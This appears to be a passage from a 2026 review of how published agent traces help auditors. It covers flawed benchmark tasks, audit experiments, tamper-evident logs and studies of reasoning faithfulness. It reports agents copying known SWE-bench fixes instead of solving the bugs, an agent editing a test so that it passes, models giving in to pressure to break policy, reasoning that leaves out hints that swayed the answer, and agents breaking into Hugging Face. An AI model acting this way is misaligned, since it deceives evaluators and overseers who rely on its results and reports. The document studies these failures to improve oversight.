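Kirgis and colleagues also used TAU-bench Airline for their case study. They ran 13 models with a simple tool-calling harness and looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did relatively worse. Two language models then read each trace, without seeing the official grade, and judged whether the agent should have passed. The researchers checked every task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In nine, the official solution broke the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading.

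Without the flawed tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score estimates how often an agent would succeed five times in a row on the same task. The increase comes mostly from averaging over fewer tasks, although Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a doubling of measured ability. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the agents had earned almost nothing on the removed tasks. The higher score is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that those tasks were unfair. Another group had found many of the same faults, which gives that judgement some independent support. The judgement also affects Liu's figure of 0.43, which follows the benchmark's own rules, including their faults.

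Kirgis and colleagues then examined 13 of the sound tasks, in which the customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The benchmark score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### Looking up the answer

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, tests agents on fixing real bugs from public software projects. The test software resets a copy of the project to its state before the fix. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that these copies still contained the project's later history, including the fix. Traces showed agents searching that history, finding the fix and copying it.

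SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from new copies of the projects. They thought the problem had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, but they had done only a quick search and had no automatic way to check older traces. They had read many traces before the report and missed the problem, partly because only recent models had begun to exploit it.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, measured the problem on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor built an agent to read 731 traces of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. The auditing agent saw each task and trace, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

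Jain also reports that the model copied a fix from the public web in 57% of runs and from the project's history in 9%. These are shares of all 731 runs, while the 63% is a share of successful runs, so the figures are not directly comparable. If the same runs produced Cursor's 87.1% score for this model, about 637 succeeded, and 63% of those is about 401, or 55% of all runs. The two copying methods add up to 66% of all runs, so some runs must then have copied a fix and still failed, or used both methods.

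Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. The score fell 14 points to 73.0%, a loss of about 103 tasks. The model had looked up the answer on 401 tasks, so it seems that it could have solved most of them without doing so. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate than the 63% of how much the shortcuts had raised the score, though it is still rough because blocking the internet also prevents legitimate research.

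Cursor was reading traces of its own runs, and Jain does not report checking the auditing agent's labels against human judgement. Cursor also has an interest in the result, because it recommends benchmarks built from private code and has one of its own. However, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor had downloaded its copies of the projects before SWE-bench removed the later history, so its agents could still use a loophole that the maintainers had closed. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes similar behaviour by Poolside's own agent, which tried to download a project's full history from GitHub after the company had cleaned up the local copy.

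### One group's runs, another group's question

Outsiders can also use published runs to answer questthat nobody had in mind when recording them. Epoch AI, a research group, had run several models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks that people had checked for clarity, to see how many tasks the models could solve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know whether maintainers of the software projects the tasks came from would accept the solutions.

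For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked project maintainers to review solutions by five models from Epoch's runs, along with the original human repairs. METR recruited the maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the maintainers found about half of the passing solutions unacceptable.

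METR could spend its effort on the reviews because Epoch had already run the agents. METR needed only the final code, not the record of how each agent wrote it. The newest models in those runs were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about the agents available at the end of 2026.

### What users found in their own logs

Users of deployed agents rarely have public traces, but Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's machine. In spring 2026, some users thought the product had become worse, so they analysed these logs and published the results. The best-known complaint appeared on Claude Code's GitHub page under an account that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked to Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD.

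The supporting analysis, benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covered 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude Code read 6.6 files for every edit until 12 February, and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. These counts of recorded actions are good evidence that the agent was working differently on this user's projects.

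Benvanik's explanation was less well supported. He argued that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning, and noted that the reasoning text disappeared from the logs between 5 and 12 March, just as quality fell. Cherny, the Claude Code engineer, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change only hid the reasoning and that the model still reasoned. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna also looked for the reasoning in saved sessions and found only an encrypted block, to which Anthropic holds the key.

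Benvanik had tried to get around this by estimating the amount of reasoning from the length of the encrypted blocks. Where the reasoning text was also available, its length and the block length had a correlation of 0.97. The estimate fell by 67% in February, before any text disappeared. Cherny did not dispute the drop and named two changes that could have contributed. From 9 February the model had decided for itself how long to reason, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium. Benvanik therefore seems to have been right that the model reasoned less, but wrong to link the decline to the missing text.

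The analysis had other weaknesses:

- The sharpest fall in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, came between the first two weeks of data, before any change that Anthropic has acknowledged. The type of work may affect this ratio a great deal.
- Benvanik had lost most of the January logs, and in March moved from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more.
- A script that caught the agent trying to stop early went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to those incidents, so a count of zero for the earlier period means little.
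- The report counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. Each prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February logs were almost certainly incomplete, and the reported 80-fold rise in requests by March is unreliable.
- Claude wrote the report, including its conclusions about its own reasoning.

In the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, the analysis's author went further and claimed that Anthropic was cutting reasoning when its servers were busy and hiding the reasoning text so that nobody would notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic denied that limited computing power was behind the changes. Logs on users' machines can't establish Anthropic's motives. Other people in the discussion searched their own logs, with mixed results, and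 one suggested that Claude was struggling because dozens of agents had filled the project with bad code.

Session logs are better evidence when they record the answer directly and nobody has to estimate it. In *I Scanned 95 Days of My Claude Code Logs*, recca0120 (2026) investigated how long Anthropic's servers kept a processed prompt for reuse. A shorter period can make a conversation more expensive to continue. Each reply in the log records whether the server stored the prompt for five minutes or an hour, so recca0120 could date a change to 6 March. The same logs showed a second change, from 9 April, that recca0120 had not seen reported anywhere.

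Cherny's later replies show how much more Anthropic could see than outsiders could. One user sent in five sessions in which Claude had invented details such as a version number and a list of software packages. Cherny compared the sessions with Anthropic's internal data and found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns with invented details, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. The user had been running at high effort all along, so the lower default had not caused the errors. Cherny suggested turning off the setting that lets the model decide how long to reason. The user tried it and reported that similar errors continued.

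### What Anthropic found

On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In force | Reported effect | Overlap with benvanik's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Four weeks |
| A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and probably faster use of paid limits | One week |
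| A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test | None |

Users were right that something was wrong. The day after the postmortem, Willison (2026) pointed out that the faults were in the harness, not the models. But none of the three changes was in force before March, and benvanik's figures had already fallen sharply in February. The postmortem doesn't explain that earlier decline or list the February change that let the model decide how long to reason, which Cherny had suspected as a cause two weeks before it was published.

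Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug had passed human and model code review and several kinds of automated test, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. It thanked users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company had earlier attributed the complaints to deliberate changes it had announced to users, and that some customers had cancelled by the time it admitted the faults.

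The version of Claude Code that leaked on 31 March came out five days after the deletion bug was introduced and ten days before the fix, so it probably contained the bug. Outsiders might still not have found the bug by reading the leaked code, because Anthropic says it came from the interaction between the agent code, Anthropic's servers and the model's reasoning. When Anthropic later asked Claude Opus 4.7 to review the change, the model found the bug only after it was given code from the other repositories involved.

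### How often does anyone read published traces?

There seems to be no count of how many people read published traces, so the evidence has to come from cases like these. HAL's team announced the release of its traces in October 2025, and Liu reported the errors about eleven months later. Liu's report was the ninth thread on the archive's discussion page. That is not much discussion for an archive of more than 21,000 runs, though people can read traces without posting about them.

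Kirgis and colleagues think log analysis is uncommon partly because of its cost and partly because evaluators face little penalty for skipping it. Most users may not read traces of their own runs either. Cherny defended hiding Claude's reasoning by saying "most people don't look at it", but gave no figures. Several people replied that they read it to catch the agent going wrong. Claude Code also deletes old session logs by default, so users who become suspicious after a few months may have no earlier logs to compare.

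Liu concludes that openness "is necessary for auditing the instrument and does not perform the audit", and proposes checks that would make some errors visible without anyone opening a trace. For example, a leaderboard could show, beside each result, the share of episodes that the grader scored and the number of times the cost total counted each model call. It could also name the grader version and label each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's. Readers would have seen at once that something was wrong with Generalist's score if its entry had read "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%".

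## How much more do auditors catch with a trace?

The outsiders who found faults in public archives didn't know how many they had missed, and nobody tried the same job without the traces, so their findings don't show how much the traces helped. Researchers can measure this by planting errors, then giving some auditors a trace and others only the agent's final report.

### Planted errors in a research report

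*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind. DiscoveryAgent is a research agent, built mainly at Stanford, that analyses data over many rounds and writes up the results. It saves every request it makes to a sub-agent, the reply, and every version of the code it writes.

The first experiment used the final report from DiscoveryAgent, which had built a program to classify variable stars, whose brightness changes over time. The researchers took 50 claims from the report and used a Claude model to falsify 25 of them. Some changes altered a number or a sample size. Others exaggerated an effect, removed a caveat or described a check the agent had never made. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol running in the Codex harness, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated the test with five different selections of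 false claims.

As the auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged an F1 score of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that were false, with recall, the share of false claims that were flagged. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. For example, if 25 claims are false and an auditor flags 24 of them plus one true claim, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.96.

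The score of 0.268 looks worse than guessing, since flagging all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67. Most likely the auditor flagged very few claims. Four correct flags and no false ones, for example, would have scored 0.28. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and "uncertain" is a reasonable verdict on a number the auditor can't check.

The test favours traces because every planted error misrepresented the record. A mistake in the research itself would appear in both the report and the trace, so the auditor would have to recognise it as a mistake. Queen and colleagues did find some mistakes of this kind using audit agents, AI assistants they built to read DiscoveryAgent's records. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense. In another project, it had downloaded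 test data it had been told to avoid. The researchers identified the round in which this happened, returned to an earlier saved state and reran the rest with tighter controls.

### Why the same auditor did worse on other traces

The researchers repeated the test with reports and traces from Kosmos, another AI research system, and from a general coding agent working on the same star data. The auditor's F1 was lower for both. Terra and Luna, two lower-tier versions of GPT-5.6, did almost as well as Sol on DiscoveryAgent's traces, but their scores dropped more than Sol's on the others.

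Kosmos had left 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and other files. The coding agent had left one folder in which logs, code, data and figures had piled up. Much of the evidence was there, but the auditors did not always find it:

- One false claim about the Kosmos data raised the coverage in one band of light from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it. The data summary did not give the true figure, just a pointer to another output.
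- Another false claim lowered the rate at which the Kosmos program confused two rare classes of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine audits caught it. The correct value was inside a notebook's output and missing from the main table of results.
- In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

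The three systems wrote different reports, so some false claims may have been easier to spot. Queen and colleagues had models rate how hard each false claim was to spot, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage among claims of similar difficulty. But they also designed DiscoveryAgent, and its traces differ from the other systems' traces in content as well as layout. Showing an auditor the same trace in different layouts would give stronger evidence about the effect of layout.

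*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 126 failed runs by teams of agents. The model had to name the step at which each run first went wrong. In one version, it read the raw log. In another, it read the same log with consecutive steps by one agent grouped together, which added no information. In a third, it first built a graph linking each piece of work to later work that relied on it, then used the graph to choose which parts of the log to read.

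| Auditing model | Right step named from raw log | From the same log, grouped by agent | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 48.4% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% |

Grouping the steps helped Opus 5 name the right step in only three more runs, and the model became slightly worse at naming the agent responsible. The two weaker models more than doubled their accuracy, so layout seems to matter most to auditors who can't use the strongest model. Even with the graph, Opus 5 named the wrong step in almost half of the runs. On a second set of runs, its accuracy was 29%.

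### What an incomplete trace hides

Even a well-organized trace is little help if the developer has left out what the auditor needs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and removed parts of the record. The full record contained each agent's full input and output at every step, along with a description of the system that included the task, prompts, tools and agent code.

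With the full record, a model found the decisive step in 30% of the runs. This fell to 23% without the system description, 19% without the inputs and 17% without either. The drop from 30% to 23% comes closest to measuring what agent code adds to a trace, although the researchers removed other information along with the code. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspect step raised its accuracy to 33%.

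These percentages are low partly because the question is hard. The experts who labelled the runs often disagreed at first about which step was decisive. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

Short summaries seem to be a poor substitute for the full record of what an agent did. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for faulty tasks in BIXBench, a biology benchmark. Together they found 83.3% of the known faults from the task materials alone, and 87.5%, or one more fault, when they also had summaries of what agents had done on the tasks. The extra material helped more on another benchmark, where the models could read the agents' full programs.

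### Eight reviewers with an hour each

In Queen and colleagues' second experiment, eight people each had an hour to review a paper as they would for a conference. The researchers had produced the paper, which described DiscoveryAgent's work on protein mutations, and planted 36 errors in it. They left out errors that were too obvious or that nobody could reasonably find in an hour. Four reviewers, chosen at random, got the paper and the code that the agent had written for the project. They could search the code by keyword but could not use AI tools. The other four also got the trace and an audit agent that answered questions about it.

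| | Paper and code | Paper, code, trace and AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (5%) | 14 (42%) |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The paper's headline figure is that reviewers with the assistant found 14 times as many errors as those without it. The four reviewers without the assistant found only one planted error between them, so finding a second would have halved the ratio to seven.

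A sample of eight reviewers can still reveal a large effect. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so if the assistant were useless, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that the four best reviewers were all in the group that had it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the trace and assistant together helped on this paper, but weak evidence about how much they would help on other papers.

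This comparison can't separate the effect of the trace from that of the assistant, because the second group had both and the first had neither. An AI assistant with only the paper and code might have found many of the same errors. Separating the effects would require a third group with the code and an assistant, and a fourth with the trace but no assistant. The automated experiment used the same auditor throughout, so it is better evidence for the value of the records. But when that auditor had only the report, it lacked the code as well as the trace, so the experiment doesn't show what the trace adds to the code.

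The result suggests that code without a trace is hard for people to audit unaided. Code shows how an agent calculated something, but a reader often has to run it to see the output. It also shows little of what the agent tried and abandoned. However, the agent wrote this code during its research, and reviewers might do better or worse with the agent code that surrounds the model.

Even the reviewers with the assistant each found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Another 19 of their findings matched none of the 36 planted errors and could be either real flaws in the original paper or false alarms.

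### A clearer display

A better display could help people who read traces themselves. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool they built on the coding agent OpenCode. It draws the agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, five using VibeTrace and five using OpenCode's native logs. Each question asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the logs.

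Every participant had a trace for every question, so the study measures the effect of the layout, not of having a trace. The researchers also designed both the display and the questions. A red mark helps when a command fails, but many faults don't involve a failed action. If the agent in the invoice example changed the test to expect the wrong date, every later step would succeed and nothing in the diagram would be red.

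*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gave people the harder task of judging whether an agent's answer was right. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. Half of the answers were wrong. For four answers, participants saw the standard trace, with text and screenshots. For the other four, they saw a redesigned version that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

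The redesign raised accuracy from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the redesign did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. The redesign also saved them about 12 seconds per answer.

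One reason may be that the list of requirements followed the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met it. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference between the displays. Twelve participants are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar weakness in 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an agent. When the agent's output contained a defect that caused no visible failure, participants often ran only general checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

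### False alarms

Auditors can lose the time a trace saves them if they chase faults that aren't there. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured such false alarms on papers written by two AI research systems. The study covered four faults, such as training a model on its test data or reporting only the best of several results. For each fault, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers had planted some of the faults.

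| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

When given only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. Adding the logs and code helped a lot, though Luo and colleagues did not test the two separately. A false-alarm rate of 30% is still a serious problem if most papers are sound. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers and ten have a particular fault. The auditor would flag about eight of the faulty papers and 27 of the sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right.

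Newer models probably do better. GPT-5.6-Sol scored an F1 of 0.965, which means at most about two mistakes per 50 claims, but it was checking claims against a record, which is easier than judging research methods.

False alarms take less time to check when the auditor has to cite its evidence. In *EAIR* (2026), an auditing agent read 100 traces from other developers' systems and reported a problem in 29. Every report quoted particular steps exactly, so a person could check it quickly. But the researchers had no independent list of the problems in those traces, and an accurate quotation can support a wrong conclusion. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that automatic detectors could follow their own rules correctly and still describe a trace misleadingly. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three models agreed only moderately with human experts who had audited the same work,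 and the paper reported the experts' estimates instead of the models'.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns an agent's whole trace into a single trust score. The team developed it during an internship programme at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The software gives the agent ten scores from 0 to 100 for things such as its plan, its choice of tools and whether its final answer agrees with what the tools returned. A language model does part of the scoring. The overall score is a weighted average, but it cannot exceed 30 if the agent scores very low on security, faithfulness to the tools or consistency of execution.

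Nag and colleagues ran five models once on each of nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with an average score of 95.1, followed by GPT-5 with 80.6. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which is one reason for caution, and AgentAudit's labels are another. "Unsafe compliance" is supposed to mean that an agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. AgentAudit gave this label to both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on an ordinary trip-planning task that contained no attack, while scoring them 91 and 90.

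The study didn't compare the scores with human verdicts or with faults planted in the traces, so it doesn't show how many errors AgentAudit catches. AgentAudit also needs a full trace and a correct answer stored in advance. Benchmarks include such answers, but a user who asks an agent to do something new usually doesn't have one.

### Who can afford to read a trace?

Few people will read a long trace from start to finish. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb. An outside auditor who uses a model to read the trace has to pay for it and depends on the model's provider to allow the request, and the provider may block the traces that most need auditing. During the experiments for *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), Anthropic's safeguards blocked some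 audit requests, mostly for traces that contained malicious behaviour. The researchers treated each blocked request as a warning about the run.

Developers can make a trace easier to read by organising it before they publish it. Auditors missed errors in the Kosmos and coding-agent traces, which suggests that developers should link each claim in the final report to the step that supports it and keep results from different versions apart. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason to include the agent's input at each step, along with its settings and code. Summaries can help readers navigate the trace, but they should link to the recorded actions. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted agents' own summaries and wanted evidence of what the agent had done.

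An outside researcher could audit a record like DiscoveryAgent's with a lower-tier model and lose little accuracy. Unorganized raw logs, even when public, are useful mainly to auditors who can pay for the best models or spend days sorting the files.

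## Is a published trace complete and true?

In most of the auditing experiments, the auditors could rely on the trace because the researchers had planted the errors in the report. An outsider can't assume that a developer's published trace of its own agent is accurate. The outsider has four separate things to check, and evidence that settles one may not help with the others.

| Question | What could go wrong in the invoice repair | What helps an outsider check |
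|---|---|---|
| Did the recorded actions happen? | The model writes that it ran the test but never called the tool | A tool call and result that the agent code recorded |
| Is anything missing? | The developer publishes one successful run and leaves out nine failures | A full list of runs, with the failures |
| Did anyone alter the record later? | Someone replaces "edited the test" with "edited the program" | Linked fingerprints, with a copy held elsewhere |
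| Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the action? | A note in a project file led the model to edit the test, but its reasoning never mentions the note | Repeated runs with and without the note |

### Who recorded each action

The agent code records the commands the agent runs and their results. It also stores statements such as "I ran the test and it passes", but only as text the model produced, so an auditor should look for a matching tool call. Logging software can also attribute actions to the wrong party, as HAL's did when it recorded the grader's actions as the agent's.

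*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on agent records and related subjects. It separates how a record was created from how it is protected against later changes, because software can protect a false entry as well as a true one. It also distinguishes what influenced an action from what justified it. For example, a trace may correctly record a false note in an agent's memory and the action it caused, even though the note was not good evidence for the action.

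*halo-record*, an open-source logging package for agents, labels each entry as either recorded as the agent acted or imported from another system's logs. An auditor who relies on an imported entry also has to trust the system that first logged it.

### A chain of three entries

The main purpose of *halo-record* is to expose later changes. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, and changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

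fingerprint of entry n = hash(content of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Suppose the agent edits the invoice test instead of repairing the program, and the agent code logs three actions. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters. Real ones in *halo-record* have 64 characters, and the first entry uses 64 zeros in place of a previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Action | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
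|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the test, which failed | 0000 | 4f1a |
| 2 | Changed the expected date in the test | 4f1a | b27c |
| 3 | Ran the test, which passed | b27c | 93e0 |

The developer later rewrites entry 2 so that the agent appears to have corrected the program. An auditor recalculates the fingerprint from the new text and gets 61d5, which doesn't match the stored b27c. If the developer stores 61d5 instead, entry 3 still lists b27c as the previous fingerprint, so the auditor finds a mismatch there. The developer can remove that mismatch only by changing entry 3, which gives entry 3 a new fingerprint, 0e88.

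The chain is now consistent again. Neither checking nor rebuilding it requires a secret key, so a developer who holds the only copy can rewrite the whole history in moments. An auditor can detect this only if someone else, called a witness in the package, recorded the original final fingerprint, 93e0, before the change. The witness stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, but none of the content. If the witness has "3 entries, 93e0", the auditor can see that the chain ending in 0e88 is a replacement. The auditor can also use the count to detect that a developer has cut off the last entry, even though the remaining two still form a valid chain.

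Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that a witness run by the developer proves nothing to a customer, so the witness has to be independent. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund the project by running a witness service. The developer can also still rewrite anything logged since last contacting the witness, so frequent contact matters.

The witness can prove only that a log still contains the entries it had when the witness recorded the log's fingerprint, although the package's documentation presents it as the way to prove that a log is complete. If the agent code never logged the edit to the test, the chain would have two entries from the start, and an honest witness would confirm that there were two.

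An intact log may also lack detail. To protect customers' data, *halo-record* stores a fingerprint and a redacted summary of each input instead of the input itself. A customer who kept the original could check it against the fingerprint, but anyone else would have to rely on the summary.

Tamper-evident logs are still uncommon. Kuan told Zorz that most of the package's users were engineers and security researchers trying it out. Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident or attested traces in the research they reviewed. There is some work on a common format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), for example, proposes hash-chained agent logs.

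### What attestation adds

A hash chain gives no information about the program that wrote it. A developer could publish agent code that logs every action, then run a modified copy that skips some. Attestation is meant to show which program ran. According to RFC Editor's *RFC 9334* (2023), it usually starts with a trusted component of the machine, which measures the other software and signs the results for another party to check. A measurement is typically a hash of the program. If it matches the hash of the published code, the checker has good evidence that the published code ran.

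The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would host TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. This standard is unrelated to Hagar's research software of the same name. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. A TRACE record is a signed file that describes the machine, the software, the policies in force, the type of data and the tools the agent used. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, reports that TRACE uses an AMD technology that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it.

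Attestation also makes published agent code more useful. If outsiders have read the code and found that every tool call passes through the logger, attestation that this code ran gives them good reason to believe that the log includes every call the program made. Neither the code nor the log alone could establish that. But the developer could still run a second, unattested copy elsewhere. If the model runs on another company's server, that company would have to provide its own attestation.

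Poireault quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that general adoption of the standard would let people set limits on agents and "prove what they actually did". The second claim is too strong. A record that lists a file-editing tool is equally valid whether the agent edited the program or the test. An attested program can also receive false information from a website and log it accurately.

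The standard is also new. In June 2026, its package page, *TRACE v0.1*, described it as a developer preview that might change in incompatible ways before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems also download packages, so we can't infer from this figure how many agents produce TRACE records.

### Runs and steps left out

A developer can mislead readers with genuine traces by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose an agent repairs the invoice program in 30% of attempts. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A developer who ran every task of this difficulty ten times could therefore publish a genuine success for nearly all of them. Readers who saw one trace per task would think the agent almost never failed. They need to know how many attempts there were. A developer could let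 them check that number by registering each run with a witness before the result is known.

A developer can also clean up the trace of a single run. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 150 studies of training data for reasoning models. They warn that clean, successful transcripts often leave out failed actions, retries and recoveries. They worry that a model trained on such transcripts can't learn which steps made the difference, but auditors lose the same information. Suppose the agent first tried to delete the invoice test, a permission rule blocked it, and only then did it repair the program. A cleaned trace would show only the repair, so readers would not learn that the agent had tried to delete the test or that the permission rule had worked.

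Li and colleagues recommend releasing replayable episodes, which include the environment's state, every action and its result, failures and retries, the success condition, and details of the agent code. With the files as they were before the blocked deletion, an outsider could restart the agent from that point fifty times and count how often it tries the deletion again. They could also remove the permission rule and see what the agent does.

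Records can also be incomplete because some logs were not saved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kuan told Zorz that the attack involved about 17,600 actions over five days and that, according to Hugging Face, investigators could retrieve only some of the logs. Zorz calculates that reading the full set at one action a minute would take twelve days without a break.

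### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Even when the agent code records a model's written reasoning exactly, that reasoning may leave out what led to the action. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't observe this directly, so they usually introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

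Anthropic published the best-known study of this kind in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes its design and repeats it with other models. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion or a supposed copy of the answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers count it as influenced and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In Anthropic's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

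Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. Models were least likely to acknowledge a claim about their own earlier answer (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge an answer taken from a key without permission (79.4%).

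These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests several possible reasons for the gap, including more explicit hints, a change in the model, and a judge that accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three methods to the same traces and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B coming seventh with one method and first with another.

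Published reasoning still contains much that the final answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted wrong answer and searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words associated with the hints. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The search was crude, since it included common words such as "source" and "pattern" that a model might use for other reasons. But a difference this large suggests that someone who reads only the answers will miss many of the influences mentioned in the reasoning.

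### When the influence comes through a tool

Agents get much of their information from files, emails and web pages rather than directly from the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information affects what a model's reasoning mentions in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*. They asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave the models evidence of the user's own views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. Some of it was a plain summary, and some was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views.

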